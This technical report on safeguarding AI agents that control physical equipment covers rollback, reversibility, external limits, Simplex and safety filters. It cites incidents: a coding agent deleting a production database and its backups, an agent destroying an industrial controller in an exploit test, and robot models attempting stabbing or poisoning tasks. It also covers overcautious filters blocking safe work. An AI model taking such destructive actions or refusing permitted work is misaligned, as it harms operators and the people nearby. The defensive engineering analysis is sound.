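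On a fast phone chip, the filter took a median of 4.7 seconds to check each action, slightly less than the 5.1 seconds a cloud model took. Checking a task with 15 actions would therefore take about 70 seconds. The filter is too slow to check every command to a robot arm that needs 20 commands a second. It could check the arm's overall plan instead, but would then miss errors in individual movements.

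The weights of a 2-billion-parameter model take up about 1.1 gigabytes at 4.5 bits each, and the screenshots and text it examines need additional memory. The phone version of MobileGrail is also quantized, so developers need to compare this filter with its unquantized version as well.

Filters for robots have to judge physical hazards. In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 and 4 billion weights to assess a camera image together with a proposed action. These models performed about as well as much larger commercial models on 329 scenarios. Models of this size could run on a robot's own computer. *RoboSafe* (2025) instead uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would normally run in the cloud and be unavailable during an outage. Fixed rules outside the model need far less computing power than either, but cover only the hazards their designers anticipated.

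### From refusals in text to actions by machines

Kadadekar and Kaya measured how models respond to harmful requests in text, and it is unclear whether the same shifts occur when a model controls a machine. An ordinary order like "Start the pump" can be dangerous when the tank is nearly full, so the agent has to understand the situation as well as the words. Refusing can also be dangerous, as with the basement pump. A copy that refuses more often, like Kaya's Llama, could therefore be safer or more dangerous in charge of a machine.

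Vision-language-action models control a robot's movements, but researchers who compress them mostly measure whether the robot completes its task. In *RLRC*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) cut memory use to as little as an eighth while keeping the original success rate. But a robot can complete a task and still pass too close to someone's hand, so a success rate alone does not show that a compressed model is as safe as the original.

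Some compressed robot models also fail at the task itself. In *AutoPruner* (2026), researchers removed eight layers from a robot model, and its success rate was either 85.8% or 13.8%, depending on which eight they removed. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) points out that small action errors compound over long tasks, so a short test may miss them.

A suitable safety test would run the original model and its compressed copy through the same physical situations. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,632 test items that could be a starting point. A model can carry out an instruction, refuse it, ask for clarification, carry it out with limits, recover by itself or call a person. Developers could count how often the copy chooses a worse response than the original, then repeat the most serious cases on the real machine with its power limited and a person at the stop button.

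## What software rollback restores and what it cannot

When an update or a bad decision damages an agent's software or data, the operator usually rolls them back to an earlier saved state. At a pumping station, for example, rollback can restore the programs and records, but it cannot remove water the agent has already pumped into a tank.

### Saved states and transactions

The simplest kind of rollback uses a snapshot, a complete copy of the data at one moment. If the station takes a snapshot at 13:00 and a fault corrupts its data at 14:00, the operator can restore the 13:00 copy but loses an hour of records. A log of every change since the snapshot reduces the loss, because the software can repeat the changes made before the fault.

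Databases also use logs to undo work that stops halfway. A transaction is a group of changes that must all take effect, or none of them can. Suppose the station sells 20 cubic metres of water, and its program has to subtract 20 from the stock and add a charge to the customer's account. The database logs each old value before changing it. If the power fails between the two changes, the database finds the unfinished transaction when it restarts and restores the old stock figure.

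*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divides actions into three kinds. A system can undo "protected" actions, such as changes to a database, and doesn't need to undo "unprotected" ones, such as changes to temporary files. Nobody can undo "real" actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray added the example of drilling a hole in a piece of metal.

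Restoring old data can be dangerous if the data describes physical things. Suppose an agent adds disinfectant to the tank at 13:30, and the operator later restores the 13:00 snapshot. The record of the dose disappears but the disinfectant stays in the water, so the agent may add a second dose. Rollback can also defeat fencing tokens. If the small computer in front of the relay returns to a state from before it received number 8, it will accept orders with number 7 again. Dose records and token numbers should therefore be kept in storage that rollback does not change, and the agent needs fresh sensor readings after a rollback, as it does after a partition.

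### Devices with two copies of their system

Many edge devices have room for two complete copies of their system software, so that a failed update does not disable them. A typical update works like this:

1. The device runs copy A while it downloads the new version as copy B.
2. It checks B's signature, marks B as a trial version and restarts.
3. A small start-up program loads B and counts the attempt.
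4. If B runs and passes its checks, the device marks it as good and keeps it.
5. If B fails three times, the start-up program loads A again.

This works well against an update that won't start or a power cut during the download, because A remains intact. Choosing the checks in step 4 is harder. A new version may run normally but break the software for the mobile modem, which leaves the station working but out of reach. The designer can require B to contact the operator's server within ten minutes, but then the station will reject a good update if the mobile network is down then.

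Some faults disable both copies. Many devices have only one start-up program, and if the power fails while the device is replacing it, there may be nothing left to load either copy. The new version may also convert the stored data into a format that the old one cannot read. A device that blocks old versions to keep attackers from reinstalling them may also block copy A. Both copies usually share one storage chip, which eventually wears out.

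If a failed update can't be reversed remotely, somebody has to visit the device. In a data centre, an engineer can usually start a replacement machine from a desk. If an update disables 2% of 1,000 pumping stations, a technician who can reach two a day needs ten working days to visit all 20. Trying the update on 50 stations first would miss the fault about 36% of the time, which is the chance that none of the 50 fails (0.98⁵⁰).

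### Compensating actions

A compensating action is a new action meant to offset an earlier one that cannot be undone. For example, an employer that underpays someone can make a second payment.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, built a method on this idea for jobs that take hours or days. Running such a job as a single transaction can block other users from the same records until it ends. A saga divides the job into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and gives each one that may need reversing a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. In the basic version, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

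T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Either the whole job succeeds, or the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order. If a program books three of four flights and cannot get the last, it cancels the three.

Compensation does not necessarily restore the earlier state. Suppose a flight had 40 reservations, a program added one, and other customers then added five, making 46. The compensating transaction must subtract one, leaving 45. If it restored the old figure of 40, it would also erase the other customers' five reservations.

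The same mistake with a machine could injure someone. Suppose an agent opens a valve from 30% to 50%, and a worker later closes it to repair the pipe. A compensating action that returned the valve to 30% would send water into the pipe during the repair.

A saga's compensating steps may not undo a physical effect. Suppose an agent reserves 20 cubic metres of water, charges a customer and opens a valve to fill their tank. If the charge fails, the agent can release the reservation. If the tank overflows, the agent can close the valve and refund the payment, but somebody still has to pump out the spilled water, dry the building and replace whatever was ruined. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest correcting a mistaken letter with a second letter and a mistaken check with a stop-payment message, but they note that it may be impossible to undo the firing of a missile.

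A later description of the method, arc42's *Saga Pattern*, uses the term "pivot" for the step after which a saga can only go forward. It recommends that any later steps be ones that will eventually succeed if the software keeps retrying them. In the water delivery, the pivot is opening the valve, so the agent should first take the payment and check that the tank has enough space. The advice about retrying is harder to follow, because a valve jammed with grit stays open however many times the agent orders it to close.

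A compensating transaction can also fail because of a bug, leaving the system unable to finish the job or cancel it. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose using a backup program or having a person make the repair. In a database, waiting for that person does little harm, because the unfinished saga locks no records and other work continues. But if a valve is jammed open and passes 2 cubic metres a minute, an hour's wait releases another 120 cubic metres.

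They also point out that a saga cannot recover from a crash unless the programs for the remaining or compensating steps survive. An edge device therefore needs to store its compensating programs locally.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends using sagas for AI agents, simulating high-risk actions before carrying them out, and limiting agents to "narrow, reversible operations" on machines. In one of the chapter's examples, an agent looking after a fleet of electric service vehicles is allowed to reduce a vehicle's power when its battery overheats, because the operator can restore the power later. This is design advice, and the example is not a test. The example also assumes that a reversible command has reversible effects, which would be wrong if the vehicle lost power while crossing a railway.

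### Four degrees of physical reversibility

Physical effects differ in what it takes to recover from them.

| Degree | Example | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible at little cost | A light goes on in an empty room | One command |
| Reversible with time and energy | The pump sends 20 cubic metres to the wrong tank | Ten minutes of pumping and about 1 kilowatt-hour |
| Repairable | A pump runs dry and burns out its motor | A new motor, a technician and perhaps several days |
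| Permanent | A robot arm crushes someone's hand | Treatment may help, but it may not restore the hand |

The energy figure is based on an assumed lift of 10 metres. Raising the water that far takes 20,000 × 9.8 × 10 = 1.96 million joules, or 0.54 kilowatt-hours, and a pump with 60% efficiency uses about 0.9 kilowatt-hours to do it.

Some effects of a command are easier to reverse than others. If an agent turns off a freezer overnight, the owner can easily restore the temperature by turning it back on, but the food inside has spoiled. The owner can buy more food, but if the freezer held a laboratory's tissue samples, they may be impossible to replace.

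Wear is easy to overlook because each action seems harmless. An agent can switch a pump on and off all day without an obvious problem. But if the pump's relay lasts for 100,000 switching cycles and the agent completes one every minute, the relay will wear out in about 69 days (100,000 ÷ 1,440). The wear is permanent, although a technician can repair the station by replacing the relay.

How far an action can be reversed also depends on the surroundings. A chemical that leaks into a concrete spill basin is fairly easy to pump out, but the same chemical probably can't be recovered from a river. Relocking a door reverses the unlocking only if no intruder has entered in the meantime. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can drive on later, but this doesn't undo the delay for a patient in an ambulance behind it.

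Zhan and colleagues say a forged "unlock door" command triggers an irreversible action. That is too strong if nobody is outside the door, but an agent often cannot tell. Google Home avoids the problem. It began letting outside AI agents control household devices in September 2026 but does not let them operate door locks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*.

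A fixed list of "reversible commands" is therefore unreliable. "Start the pump" would belong on it when the tank holds 60 cubic metres but not when it holds 99.

### How much time an overseer has

An overseer, whether a person or a program, can prevent an irreversible effect only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to the point of no return.

All four times matter, so a fast alarm is of little use if the decision is slow.

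In the home testbed, sending a command and confirming its result took 117 milliseconds. A stop order would take another 64 milliseconds (36.4 + 27.6) if it reached the broker and switched the device as quickly as the commands in that test, so detection and stopping would together take 181 milliseconds. The table shows how much time remains for the decision, assuming that a device passes its point of no return when it finishes moving and that it accepts a stop order before then.

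| Action | Time to the point of no return | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state relay switches | Under 5 milliseconds | None |
| Door lock opens | About 500 milliseconds | About 320 milliseconds |
| Motorized valve opens | 1 to 2 seconds | 0.8 to 1.8 seconds |
| Tank fills from 60 cubic metres | 20 minutes | Almost 20 minutes |
| Tank fills from 95 cubic metres | 2.5 minutes | Almost 2.5 minutes |

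A simple program can decide in 320 milliseconds, but a person cannot read an alert and respond that quickly. A language model that needs three seconds for each decision would be too slow even for the valve.

The moment a device finishes moving is only a rough guide to when it is too late to prevent harm. The relay switches in 5 milliseconds, but if it starts the filling pump, the overseer still has 20 minutes before the tank overflows. If the same relay starts a metal press with someone's hand inside, the overseer has almost no time to stop it.

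A valve can cause harm before it finishes moving. Suppose a valve on a chemical tank takes two seconds to open and passes 100 litres a minute when fully open. A monitor reverses the valve after one second, when it is half open, and closing it takes another second. The flow averages 25 litres a minute over those two seconds, so about 0.8 litres escape even though the intervention succeeded.

A lost connection lengthens the detection time. If the link to the pumping station fails just as the pump starts, a 20-minute outage leaves the operator no time to respond, so the station needs a lease or another local way to stop the pump.

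Designers can also delay actions that cannot be undone. A ten-second countdown before the chemical valve opens would give a person a chance to cancel the command. The same countdown would be dangerous on a valve that has to open immediately to relieve pressure.

### Irreversible actions in the cloud

Cloud agents also take irreversible actions. In April 2026, a coding agent using Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes rental-management software. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the backups were in the same storage volume as the database, and that the newest copy the company could recover was three months old.

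Most people cannot notice, decide and intervene within nine seconds, so the time condition also applies in the cloud. Money can be hard to recover once a recipient has withdrawn it, and a company cannot undo the disclosure of a medical record after strangers have read it. Cloud agents can also act on a larger scale, since one command can affect thousands of customers, while a pump moves only 2 cubic metres a minute.

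Edge agents are therefore not the only agents that can do irreversible harm. One difference is that people can copy data before anything goes wrong, but they cannot restore a hand or a river from a copy. PocketOS would have lost much less if it had kept a recent backup somewhere the agent could not reach. A backup helps only when data is destroyed, because it cannot make leaked data secret again.

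Physical harm can keep growing after the agent's program stops, whereas a damaged database usually stays as it is until someone repairs it. Recovering from physical harm also requires people, parts and access to the site, which take longer to arrange than another server.

### The record of physical damage

Documented cases of physical damage by language-model agents are very rare. The clearest comes from a test by Forescout, a company that studies the security of connected devices. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an attack to a different model of industrial controller, a small computer that runs machinery such as pumps. When they asked the agent to extend the attack, one of its programs permanently disabled the real controller they were testing.

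Forescout notes that the agent did what the researchers had asked and still destroyed the device. The company sees a more immediate risk in an authorized agent taking a wrong action than in an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller. But the agent destroyed only one device, in a deliberate attack exercise, and the researchers had guided it extensively. The case shows that such an agent can ruin hardware by mistake, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

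Anyone who counts only "incidents" may miss even this case. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) classifies it as a hazard, a category for possible future harm, on the grounds that no harm had been reported. Yet the same entry describes the destroyed hardware and lists property damage as a type of harm. Its explanation for the classification is AI-generated, so the contradiction may be a labelling error.

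The RoboHarm tests, which the group Robocurve published in September 2026, examined whether AI models controlling real two-armed robots would attempt dangerous tasks. Researchers ordered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 to perform five such tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials. Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task.

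The tests included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, gives a rate of 97%, but the robots refused in 22 of 300 trials, which would leave at most 93%. The two figures could both be right if some robots attempted a task after refusing it, or if the 97% covers only some of the trials. The hazards were staged and the orders were deliberate, so the results measure how often the robots obeyed and cannot be counted as accidents.

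Other cases involve connected machines but no damage by a language-model agent. Zhan and colleagues cite a February 2026 breach in which compromised credentials gave access to about 7,000 DJI robot vacuums, but they mention no physical damage. Driverless cars have a much fuller accident record, but they are a different kind of system.

There appears to be no well-documented public case of a language-model agent injuring someone or damaging property in ordinary use. This is weak evidence of safety, because few such agents control powerful machines and a company may record an agent's mistake as an equipment fault. Even a record without accidents would be reassuring only after many operating hours. If agents had run for 10,000 hours without an accident, and accidents happened at random, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 hours (the usual 95% upper limit). For a machine that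 runs day and night, that would be one about every 139 days.

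## Safety limits enforced outside the model

Engineers cannot yet show from accident records that a model will never issue a dangerous command, so they add limits that hold whatever the model outputs. A separate mechanism allows, changes or blocks the actions the model proposes. If the agent at the pumping station issues a command to fill the tank to 120 cubic metres, a small program in front of the relay can reject it. If that program fails too, a float switch can cut the pump's power.

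Microsoft advises that model output "should recommend actions, not authorize them". Text that a model reads can mislead it, and its output can vary for the same input, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same input. Lindahl (2025), in an article for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, reports that researchers tested several language models and found that some judged it acceptable for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. The researchers concluded that such models should not be the only systems controlling physical robots.

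The separate mechanism is useful only if the model cannot bypass it. Microsoft therefore wants it to hold the credentials for the equipment and release them only for approved actions. In the home testbed of Zhan and colleagues, any program with access to the message broker could command the devices directly, so a checking program would have protected them only if the broker had rejected commands from all other programs.

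### Layers from software to hardware

The table shows how the usual layers could work at the pumping station.

| Layer | What it does at the station | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed-action list with bounded values | Accepts only "stop" and "fill to" a target between 20 and 95 cubic metres | An allowed order can be wrong at that moment |
| Rate limit | Allows one pump start every five minutes | One start can be enough to cause a flood |
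| Runtime monitor | Stops the pump at a fixed water level | It depends on the level sensor |
| Watchdog timer | Cuts the pump's power if the control program freezes | It misses a program that runs normally but decides badly |
| Interlock | Cuts the pump's power when a float rises | The float can jam |
| Emergency stop | Cuts the power when a worker presses a button | Somebody has to be there |
| Spring-return valve | Closes the inlet when the power fails | Grit can hold the valve open |

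When the agent asks for 120 cubic metres, it is usually better for the program to reject the request than to lower the figure to 95 and carry on. A target above the tank's capacity suggests that the agent has misunderstood something, and a silent correction would hide the mistake.

A rate limit mainly prevents wear and runaway loops. If the pump started every five minutes instead of every minute, its relay would last 347 days instead of 69. The limit should apply only to starts, because a limit on stops could keep the pump running when it should be off.

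A runtime monitor checks the state of the machine as well as the orders it receives. Rüb and Gerhards describe a hard-coded layer, with no AI in it, that checks every action before the device carries it out, for example to prevent an agent from overheating a boiler.

A watchdog timer is a small circuit that counts down and, at zero, cuts the power or restarts the computer. The control program has to keep resetting it, so if the program freezes, the timer soon runs out. With a ten-second timer, a freeze lets in about 330 litres of water. A lease, which the operator has to renew, also stops a healthy program that has lost contact.

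The watchdog's timeout has to be longer than the longest normal cycle. In the earlier emergency example, a model on a hot chip took 24 seconds to produce and check a command, so a ten-second watchdog tied to that model would shut down the station during the emergency. It is better to tie the watchdog to the simple program that reads the water level, which should reset the timer only after comparing a new reading with the limit. If a separate routine did nothing but reset the timer, the watchdog would not trip when the rest of the software hung.

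Somebody can change the numbers in a software limit, a weakness that hardware limits mostly avoid because a device such as a float switch can't be raised over the network. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of an attacker who raises the trigger of a pressure alarm from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. The alarm still works as programmed, but it goes off far too late. An agent should not have permission to edit its own limits either.

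The Canadian Centre recommends independent emergency stops and spring-return valves wherever no safe fallback exists without the AI. It also wants shutdown controls that do not rely on the AI's cooperation. In a spring-return valve, a motor works against a spring, and the spring moves the valve to its resting position whenever the power goes off. The designer still has to choose the right resting position for the machine.

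### Why the limit has to act at 97 cubic metres

A limit has to act before the danger point, because checking and stopping take time. Suppose the station's monitor reads the level once a minute, and the pump takes 30 seconds to slow down, since a sudden stop can send a damaging surge of pressure through the pipe. In the worst case, the water passes the limit just after a reading. The pump then runs for another 1.5 minutes, so the highest safe limit is

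100 − 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 97 cubic metres.

A limit set at 100 cubic metres could let 3 cubic metres spill onto the floor. If the sensor can read 1 cubic metre too low, the limit has to come down to 96. A pump with five times the flow rate would need a limit of 100 − 10 × 1.5 = 85, before allowing for sensor error. If a technician installed that pump and left the old setting, the limit would no longer prevent a spill.

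### When the level sensor is wrong

Suppose the level sensor sticks at 80 cubic metres. The agent keeps filling the tank towards its target of 95, and the monitor, which relies on the same false reading, does not intervene because 80 is below 97. The tank overflows as it would have done without any limits.

A float switch doesn't need a sensor reading, software or a network, so it fails for different reasons than controls that do. The float rises with the water and opens an electrical contact at, say, 99 cubic metres, which cuts the pump's power. Stopping the pump abruptly could damage the pipe, but by then the alternative is a flood. The float should have its own contact in the power circuit, because if it only sent a signal to the agent's relay, it could not stop the pump when the relay's contacts had welded together.

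Software can detect some sensor faults by comparing readings with expected values. If the pump has run for five minutes, the volume should have risen by 10 cubic metres, and an unchanged reading is a good reason to stop. Slow sensor drift is harder to detect this way.

A float switch can also break without anyone noticing, because it does nothing in normal operation. If it breaks λ times a year on average, and a technician tests it every T years and repairs it at once, it is out of order for a fraction of the time equal to roughly

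λT ÷ 2.

If a switch breaks once in ten years on average and is tested yearly, the chance that it is broken when needed is about 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 5%. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%. Regular tests matter as much as the quality of the switch, and the Canadian Centre recommends them for shutdown controls.

### The Simplex architecture

Many machines need a more capable safeguard than an off switch. Sha (2001) proposed using "simplicity to control complexity" in a design now known as Simplex. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

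A later paper, Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast one with a timer and prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items. If it finishes in time, a simple check tests whether the list is in order. If it is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program has many bugs.

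A machine's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex checks something easier, namely whether the machine could still recover afterwards:

1. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify proposes a command.
2. A simple checker calculates the state the machine would be in after that command.
3. If a simple, trusted controller could keep the machine safe from there, the machine carries out the command.
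4. Otherwise the checker rejects the command, and the trusted controller takes over.

At the pumping station, the trusted controller only has to switch the pump off. The pump delivers at most 1 cubic metre while it slows down, so the controller can recover from any level up to 99 cubic metres. An order to pump for another minute adds 2 cubic metres. The checker can allow this order at 97, which leads to 99, but not at 98, which leads to 100 with the pump still running. This is the same limit as before, but the reasoning also works for machines with more complicated movements.

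Sha gives two examples that long predate language models. After surgery, a patient can press a button for more painkiller. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, so the drug pump must be safe however often they press it. The Boeing 777 has sophisticated flight-control software and a second controller based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated software should keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can handle.

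Simplex works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple, trusted part and that part runs on time. Both conditions can easily fail on an edge device if the language model and the checker share one chip's memory and cooling. Putting the trusted part on a separate microcontroller avoids this. Building a trusted controller that can always return the system to a safe state is harder. Switching off is enough for the filling pump but not for a car in traffic or a robot carrying a pan of hot oil.

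### Control barrier functions

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) distinguishes designs that switch to a verified controller, as Simplex does, from filters that change the proposed action as little as possible. Many of these filters use a control barrier function, which is a formula for the remaining safety margin. The margin *h* is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. In its simplest form, the rule is

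dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin can shrink no faster than a rate proportional to what is left of it. The closer the machine gets, the more slowly it has to approach, so it never crosses the limit.

For the tank, the margin is h = 100 − V, where V is the volume of water. Pumping at a rate *q* shrinks the margin at that rate, so the rule becomes

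q ≤ α × (100 − V).

With α = 0.4 per minute, the pump may run at its full 2 cubic metres a minute until the tank holds 95 cubic metres. At 97.5 it may deliver 1 cubic metre a minute, and at 99 only 0.4. This requires an adjustable-speed pump, since one that runs only at full speed would have to stop at 95. The rule also assumes that the pump responds at once. If it doesn't, the designer has to allow for the delay, for example by replacing 100 with 97.

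For a robot arm, *h* can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. With α = 10 per second, the arm may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when the obstacle is 5 centimetres away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. The filter calculates the permitted movement closest to the one the model proposed.

### Tests on robot arms

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added such a filter, called AEGIS, to π0.5, one of the vision-language-action models in the moving-target tests. They placed everyday objects in the way of a simulated arm and ran 1,600 attempts. The filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. The arm also completed 67.5% of tasks, up from 57.8%, partly because it no longer knocked over objects that then hid its target.

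AEGIS covers only the robot's hand and considers only the one obstacle that a vision-language model picks out as most dangerous. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) extended the protection to the whole arm and whatever it is holding. They also retested AEGIS under the same conditions as their own filter.

| Result in simulation | No filter | AEGIS | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
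| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Task completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many attempts with collisions as AEGIS, but did not have more clean successes. In one group of tasks, it lowered the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, often because the model kept trying to pick up something that the filter blocked it from touching, but clean successes still nearly doubled. Avoidance fell to 76.7% when the filter did not protect the held object.

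A mathematical guarantee that the arm never crosses the limit prevents collisions only if the system perceives obstacles correctly. Hu and colleagues trace the remaining collisions mainly to perception. Their system sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place or underestimated its size. As with the stuck level sensor, the limit was enforced using wrong measurements. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) likewise found that filters worked more reliably with the true positions of objects than with camera images.

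The calculation itself is fast. AEGIS takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle, although this seems to exclude the large model that picks out the obstacle. VLPSA takes 8.5 milliseconds because it maps only the work area in 1-centimetre cells and everything else in 3-centimetre cells. With 1-centimetre cells everywhere, it would take 262 milliseconds, too slow to keep up with a moving person. Both teams measured these times on a desktop graphics card, so a robot's own computer would probably take longer.

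VLPSA ran 150 times a second on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The arm moved a banana into a bowl twice without a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues give no success rates for the real arm, and they note that an obstacle can move too fast for the sensors or motors to keep up.

### Harms that depend on meaning

A filter that prevents collisions will let a robot put a knife in a toy basket if the robot doesn't hit anything. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Astra controlling a small real arm. The control software limited only the arm's position and speed. Grover ordered the robot to put a knife in a toy basket, vitamins in a children's snack bowl and chocolate on a cat's plate, five times each. The model attempted all 15 trials and completed four. The other 11 failed because the arm was clumsy. Of 44 cautious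 remarks in the model's notes, 42 were about the robot's movement, such as the risk of dragging the blade.

Grover then asked the same model, before any movement, whether it would carry out the order. The model declined all 15 harmful orders and none of the 15 harmless ones. The check requires one extra call to the model. But Grover ran it on recorded images rather than in a working robot, and with only 15 harmful orders, the true detection rate could be as low as 80%. Nobody has tested whether a safety reminder in the robot's ordinary instructions would work as well.

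*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to screen orders before a robot acts on them. The test set of 230 orders included 100 unsafe and 83 safe ones.

| System | Type | Unsafe orders allowed | Safe orders allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELP | Fixed constraints | 26% | 85.5% |
| RoboGuard | Fixed constraints | 39% | 74.7% |
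| GPT-4o | Language model as judge | 0% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model as judge | 0% | 12.0% |
| SafeGate | Both | 0% | 92.8% |

In SafeGate, the researchers' own system, a language model lists the possible hazards and any missing information, and a program matches each hazard to a template written by people. Fixed rules then determine whether to authorize the order, reject it or ask a person a question. The final decision is predictable, but it depends on the model's list, so a hazard that the model overlooks never reaches the rules. The researchers wrote the first templates, so SafeGate may perform worse on orders collected by others.

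Fixed constraints work well on the hazards their writers anticipated, so a high published success rate may not carry over to other hazards. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, reports that RoboGuard cut unsafe actions from over 90% to under 2.5% in its developers' tests. In a simulation by Obi and colleagues, however, RoboGuard authorized 28 of 30 hazardous tasks. Their scenarios included orders that were dangerous because information was missing, such as "bring the bottle to the person" when nobody has said what the bottle contains.

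### Permitted actions in the wrong situation

The station's list of allowed actions includes "Fill to 95", which could still drown someone cleaning inside the tank. Attaching conditions to each action partly addresses this risk. SafeGate uses conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions that must hold before a particular step, and conditions that stop everything. At the station, the level would have to stay below 97 throughout, the hatch would have to be shut before the pump started, and a burst pipe would stop the pump.

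These conditions work only for things the station can sense. For the rest, the worker needs direct control. Before climbing in, they can open a switch in the pump's power supply, padlock it open and keep the key, so that the pump cannot start even if the agent commands it to.

### False stops

Each added check can also stop safe work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six safety filters on a simulated household robot given 300 safe tasks. The filters wrongly stopped between 1.67% and 91% of these tasks. With AgentSpec, which uses only fixed rules and added practically no delay, the robot completed 63.8% of the tasks, compared with 64.8% without a filter. With RoboSafe, which has a language model examine every movement, it completed only 11.3%, with an average delay of 22.8 seconds per task. A low rate of false stops is not enough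 to show that a filter works well, because a filter that never intervened would have a rate of zero.

Even the best of these rates could frustrate staff. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 tasks a month and one of them is dangerous. At a false-alarm rate of 1.67%, the filter would stop about 17 safe tasks for each dangerous one. Staff who find that the alarm is nearly always wrong may start to override it without looking or switch it off, in which case a weaker filter that they left on would be safer.

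Designers can avoid much of this by setting hard limits outside the range of normal operation. The station's agent stops at 95 cubic metres and the monitor acts at 97, so the monitor trips only when something has gone wrong. The Canadian Centre suggests reserving immediate action for serious events and leaving minor anomalies for later review. If staff need to bypass a limit, the bypass can expire after an hour, so nobody has to remember to turn the protection back on.

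### A second model as the checker

A second language model can judge meaning where fixed rules cannot, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Sha questioned the common belief that diverse software makes a system robust, and two language models trained on much the same text may not be very diverse.

Suppose an agent makes 100 dangerous mistakes. If a checking model misses 10% of them at random, 10 get through. If 40 of the mistakes come from a blind spot that both models share, the checker misses all 40 and 10% of the other 60, so 46 get through.

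Grover's check used the same model and still caught everything, which suggests that the robot failed because of how the control software framed the task, not because the model couldn't recognize the hazard. Asking the model again helps with that kind of failure but would not help with a hazard it can't recognize.

In *3D Guard-Layer*, Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025) propose building the checking model into the hardware. A layer stacked on the main AI chip would run "shadow" models that monitor the main model and could take over from it. Some versions would give the shadow models their own sensors, which would help for the same reason that a float switch does. A checking model is a reasonable addition if it can only block actions and can never permit something that a fixed limit forbids.

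### When a person has to approve

Microsoft advises independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour for high-consequence and irreversible actions, because a permitted action can still be unsafe. Human approval is too slow for a relay that switches in 5 milliseconds. It works best for actions that are rare, can wait a few minutes and depend on something the machine cannot sense, such as whether anyone is inside a tank.

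Asking a person for approval too often defeats the purpose, because someone who approves 200 requests a day will probably stop reading them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that overly cautious robots can also overwhelm their operators and cause delays, much as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout.

Every request for approval also needs a default for when nobody answers, because the link may be down or the operator asleep. Nowaczyk recommends that an agent whose checks fail do nothing, explain why and call a person. That is sensible for most actions but not for running a basement pump in a storm, so each action needs its own default.

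| Action at the pumping station | Who approves it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fill to a target within the limits | Nobody | The agent goes ahead |
| Drain the tank for cleaning | The operator | The tank stays full |
| Raise the maximum level | An engineer | The old level stays in force |
| Cut the pump's power at 99 cubic metres | Nobody, because there is no time | The float switch acts |

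Approvals, like other orders, can arrive late, so each one should include an expiry time and the range of water levels for which it is valid. The program in front of the relay should check both before it starts the pump.

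## How deployments are tested and what the rules require

Safeguards can fail in combination even if each one works when tested alone. A lease, a watchdog and a local model may each pass their own tests, but the pumping station may still flood when the link drops on a hot day. Engineers can find such failures through fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and recording what the machine does.

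### Causing faults in one device

The test should use the exact build that will go into service, with the same compressed model, software versions and settings on the same kind of device. A compressed copy can behave differently from the original, and a computer in a hot cabinet can be slower than the same computer on a desk. Engineers can simulate the water by connecting the station's real computer and relay to a program that imitates the tank and its sensor, so an overflow does no damage.

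| Fault | How to cause it | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Unplug the modem for 5 seconds, 2 minutes or 12 hours, at different points in a task | The local model continues a bad plan |
| Late messages | Hold a start order for 15 minutes, then deliver it | The relay accepts outdated orders |
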